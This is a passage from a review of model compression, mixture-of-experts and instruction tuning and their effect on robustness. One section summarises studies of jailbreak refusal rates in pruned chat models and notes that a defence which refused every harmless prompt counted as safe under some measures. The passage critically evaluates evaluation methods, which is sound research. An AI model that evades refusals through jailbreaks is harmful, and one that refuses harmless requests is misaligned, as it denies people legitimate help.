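Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (small language models), pruned three language models of seven to eight billion weights, without retraining them. They used two methods. SparseGPT adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for the missing ones, while Wanda removes weights that are small or that receive weak signals. Besides removing scattered weights, they tried a fixed pattern that removes two of every four neighbouring weights, which suits some graphics chips. The robustness scores, out of 100, were:

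| Model | Dense | Scattered, SparseGPT | Scattered, Wanda | Two in four, SparseGPT | Two in four, Wanda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 68.90 | 63.84 | 64.41 | 61.82 | 59.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.62 | 60.57 | 61.04 | 56.76 | 47.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.05 | 58.64 | 61.01 | 53.37 | 56.48 |

Every pruned model scored lower than its dense original, and removing weights in a fixed pattern lowered scores more than removing scattered weights. Compression alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because Qwen2.5-7B's score rose slightly, to about 68, when Lin and colleagues stored its weights in four bits each.

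The score averages several tests, including altered sentences, altered instructions and text unlike the training data. Without a separate accuracy figure for ordinary text, it can't show whether pruning made the models easier to mislead or just worse at language, though the second is quite likely. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.36 to 7.58 as the share of weights removed by size went from 10% to 50%.

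*LLMCBench* (2024) scores a compressed model's robustness by dividing its accuracy on difficult text by the original model's. This ratio doesn't separate a loss of robustness from a general loss of accuracy. Suppose the original model gets 90% of ordinary questions and 60% of altered ones right, and the pruned model gets 75% and 50%. The robustness ratio is 0.83, which looks like a loss of robustness, but the pruned model's accuracy on ordinary questions has fallen by the same proportion.

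### Pruned language models and harmful requests

Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an attempt to get around those refusals. The model succeeds by refusing instead of by answering correctly, and no perturbation budget limits how much the attacker can change the input.

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, found that moderate pruning made refusals more common in two of three models from 2023. They used Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers, without retraining, and tested each model on 2,250 jailbreak prompts. LLaMA-2 Chat's refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5 points across five categories of request at 20% sparsity, but at 30% it fell below that of the unpruned model. Vicuna also refused more often after pruning, but Mistral, which had the lowest refusal rate before pruning, did not.

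A higher refusal rate isn't necessarily an improvement. A model needs to understand a request to judge whether it is harmful, but it can refuse with the same few sentences every time. If a dense model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and a pruned model refuses 88% and 13%, the pruned model is more likely to refuse any request but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

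In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), removing 3% of a model's weights uniformly made it modestly safer but cut its usefulness score to 2.70, compared with 7.95 for a model with a standard form of safety training. Removing weights selected for their link to unsafe answers worked much better, so the choice of weights matters here as it does for images. A comparison method that doesn't use pruning eliminated unsafe answers but also refused every harmless prompt. *UniComp* (2026) counts needless refusals in its safety score to account for this problem.

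Hasan and colleagues argue that their models had not lost ability, because benchmark scores barely changed. At 20% sparsity, LLaMA-2's score fell from 48.3 to 47.5 on a broad knowledge test and from 19.7 to 18.2 on school mathematics. None of these benchmarks measures refusals of harmless requests. Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study of models stored with fewer bits, in which 5% to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong although overall accuracy fell by less than 2%.

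Hasan and colleagues counted irrelevant and inadequate answers as successful jailbreaks, so only real refusals improved the score. This rules out another explanation, that a damaged model might produce harmless nonsense when it tries to comply, which some measures would count as safe. The scoring method can matter a lot, since researchers often detect refusals by searching for stock phrases, as *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes.

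Hasan and colleagues' other tests provide little further evidence. An automated attack succeeded on four of ten requests against the dense LLaMA-2, and on five, four, none and four at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity. They report the result at 30% as statistically significant (p = 0.03), but an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09, even before correcting for the four comparisons. On a separate set of 5,720 prompts, refusals rose only from 5,699 to 5,706 at 20% sparsity.

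### Mixture-of-experts networks

Sending each input to only a few experts could make a network more or less robust. An expert that handles a narrower range of inputs may be able to respond less strongly to small changes, but an attacker might push an input across the border between two experts that give very different outputs. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) analyse both effects in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*.

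Suppose a model receives inputs of the form (a, 0) or (0, b), and the correct output is the nonzero number. A single linear model needs weights (1, 1), which have an ℓ2 length of 1.41. Two linear experts, one for each kind of input, need only (1, 0) and (0, 1), which each have length 1. An ℓ2 attacker can therefore move the single model's output 1.41 times as far as an expert's. Puigcerver and colleagues show that with E equally sensitive experts whose inputs lie in perpendicular directions, each expert's Lipschitz constant is smaller than the dense model's by a factor of √E. This assumes that the choice of expert is fixed, so the attacker can't change it.

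For a smooth mixture, which blends the experts' outputs, they bound the effect of changing the routing. If two experts have equal weight for an input, the extra sensitivity is at most

¼ · |f₁ − f₂| · ‖s₁ − s₂‖,

where f₁ and f₂ are the experts' outputs and s₁ and s₂ are the router's weights for them. Routing does little harm if neighbouring experts agree near the border. Practical networks select a few experts outright, so their outputs can jump, and the bound doesn't cover them.

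The experiments compared a vision transformer with a mixture-of-experts version, in which every second feedforward layer had 32 experts, two of them active for each image patch. Under 40-step PGD and 100-step Auto-PGD, the mixture-of-experts version had a lower error on ImageNet over a wide range of ℓ∞ budgets. Its error was still lower when both networks had adversarial fine-tuning.

According to the abstract, the two networks use the same amount of computation, but the mixture needed 12.4 billion operations per image and the dense network 8.9 billion. The mixture also had a lower error on clean images, 17.8% against 19.3%. A larger dense network, with 17.9 billion operations, roughly matched the mixture both with and without an attack. The mixture's benefit is therefore mainly efficiency, with little sign that it is more robust than an equally accurate dense network.

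In one layer, PGD changed about a fifth of the router's expert choices and Auto-PGD about half. Since the mixture still kept its advantage, Puigcerver and colleagues conclude that neighbouring experts give similar outputs near the border between them. On ImageNet, networks with more than two experts were all about equally robust, so the √E effect did not appear. Puigcerver and colleagues also attacked the part of the loss that spreads inputs evenly across experts, but this did not make the attack more effective. They report no gradient-free attack, although the jump between experts could mask gradients much as k-winners-take-all did.

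In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) put experts into ResNets trained on CIFAR-100. This improved robustness to PGD and Auto-PGD modestly after ordinary training and more after adversarial training. Using two experts per input was consistently better than using one, but doubled the computation in the expert layer. Adding experts helped only up to about eight.

Routing sometimes failed during training. With one load-balancing method, the router sent nearly all the images to a few experts, which then received most of the adversarial training. Some of these experts were more robust on their own than the whole network with its router. Pavlitska and colleagues also cite earlier work in which mixtures and dense networks behaved similarly under adversarial training, so the benefit may depend on the design.

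*MoE-RBench* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared three mixture-of-experts language models with dense models that use a similar number of weights per word. The models had to judge whether one sentence implies another. They were tested on SNLI, the ordinary test set; SNLI-hard, which removes superficial clues; and ANLI, which contains examples that people wrote to fool earlier models. For ANLI, the models also trained on examples of that kind.

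| Dense model and mixture | SNLI | SNLI-hard | ANLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5-base and Switch-base | 90.95% → 92.01% | 80.20% → 82.40% | 48.26% → 50.36% |
| Pythia-410M and MoLM-350M | 89.17% → 90.43% | 77.44% → 81.15% | 45.48% → 48.10% |
| OpenLlama-3B and LlamaMoE-3B | 93.14% → 92.44% | 83.33% → 83.73% | 55.26% → 57.21% |

Chen and colleagues report that the mixtures had an average advantage of 2.41 points over the dense models on the difficult tests. They argue that this doesn't come only from the mixtures' larger total size, because the advantage was smaller on ordinary sentences. But the dense models also made more errors on the difficult tests than on ordinary sentences, which left more room for improvement. Switch-base made 12% fewer errors than T5-base on SNLI and 11% fewer on SNLI-hard, so its relative advantage was about the same on both.

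The Llama pair is better evidence of robustness, because the mixture did worse on SNLI and better on both difficult tests. But LlamaMoE comes from a seven-billion-weight model, more than twice the size of its dense counterpart. None of these tests attacks the model itself, so they don't show whether an attacker could exploit the router. The same question matters for refusals, since Marbut and Wheeler (2026) found in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* that refusal behaviour is spread unevenly across a model's components.

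### Instruction tuning on many tasks

Instruction tuning trains a language model on many tasks, each with a written instruction, so that it can follow instructions for new tasks. It is probably the largest-scale use of multi-task training. One might expect a model trained on more than a thousand tasks to cope better with altered wording.

The studies here offer little support for that. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) tested three early families of instruction-tuned models, Flan-T5, Alpaca and T0, and found that they did not handle instructions unlike those in their training very well. It also cites work in which an instruction-tuned T5 withstood altered instructions when the prompt included worked examples, but less so without them. *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions* (2022) used over 1,600 tasks to examine how much performance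 varies when instructions change, and warns that models may miss small changes that a person would easily notice.

Sensitivity to wording after training on so many tasks is evidence against the idea that multi-task training is enough to make a model robust. The extra tasks may still have had an effect, but measuring it requires comparing the same model trained on fewer tasks. Flan-T5, Alpaca and T0 don't provide that comparison because they differ in their underlying models and training data as well as their tasks. A direct test would tune copies of one model on the same number of examples, drawn from one task, ten tasks or a thousand, and then run the same attack on each copy. The attack would need to search for the most damaging wording, since an unfamiliar instruction is a much milder test than an adversarial one.

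### Results by domain

| Domain | Claim | Attack or test | Result | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech recognition | Extra training tasks make a forced transcript harder to obtain | White-box targeted PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.0, up to 2,000 steps | Score against the attacker's sentence 17.25 points higher than the decoder alone | No adaptive attack, and scores were still falling at 2,000 steps |
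| Robot control | Pruning cannot make a policy less robust | Four attacks on sensor readings, under ℓ∞ | Higher average reward under attack in 11 of 12 cases | The proof covers only a loose upper bound, and the authors chose sparsity after seeing the results |
| Language, altered text | Pruning lowers robustness | Fixed sets of altered and unfamiliar text | Lower scores for every pruned model | No separate measure of lost general ability |
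| Language, harmful requests | Moderate pruning strengthens refusals | 2,250 jailbreak prompts and a ten-request automated test | LLaMA-2 refused 8.5 points more at 20% sparsity, but less than the dense model at 30% | No count of refusals of harmless requests |
| Vision, mixture of experts | Routing to a few experts improves robustness | PGD and Auto-PGD, under ℓ∞ | Lower error under attack than a smaller dense network | A larger dense network of similar clean accuracy was about as robust |
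| Language, mixture of experts | Mixtures are more robust than dense models | Fixed sets of difficult sentence pairs | Average advantage of 2.41 points | Larger total size, and no attack on the model itself |
| Language, instruction tuning | Training on many tasks helps with altered wording | Unfamiliar or altered instructions | Models remained sensitive to wording | No controlled comparison of the number of tasks |
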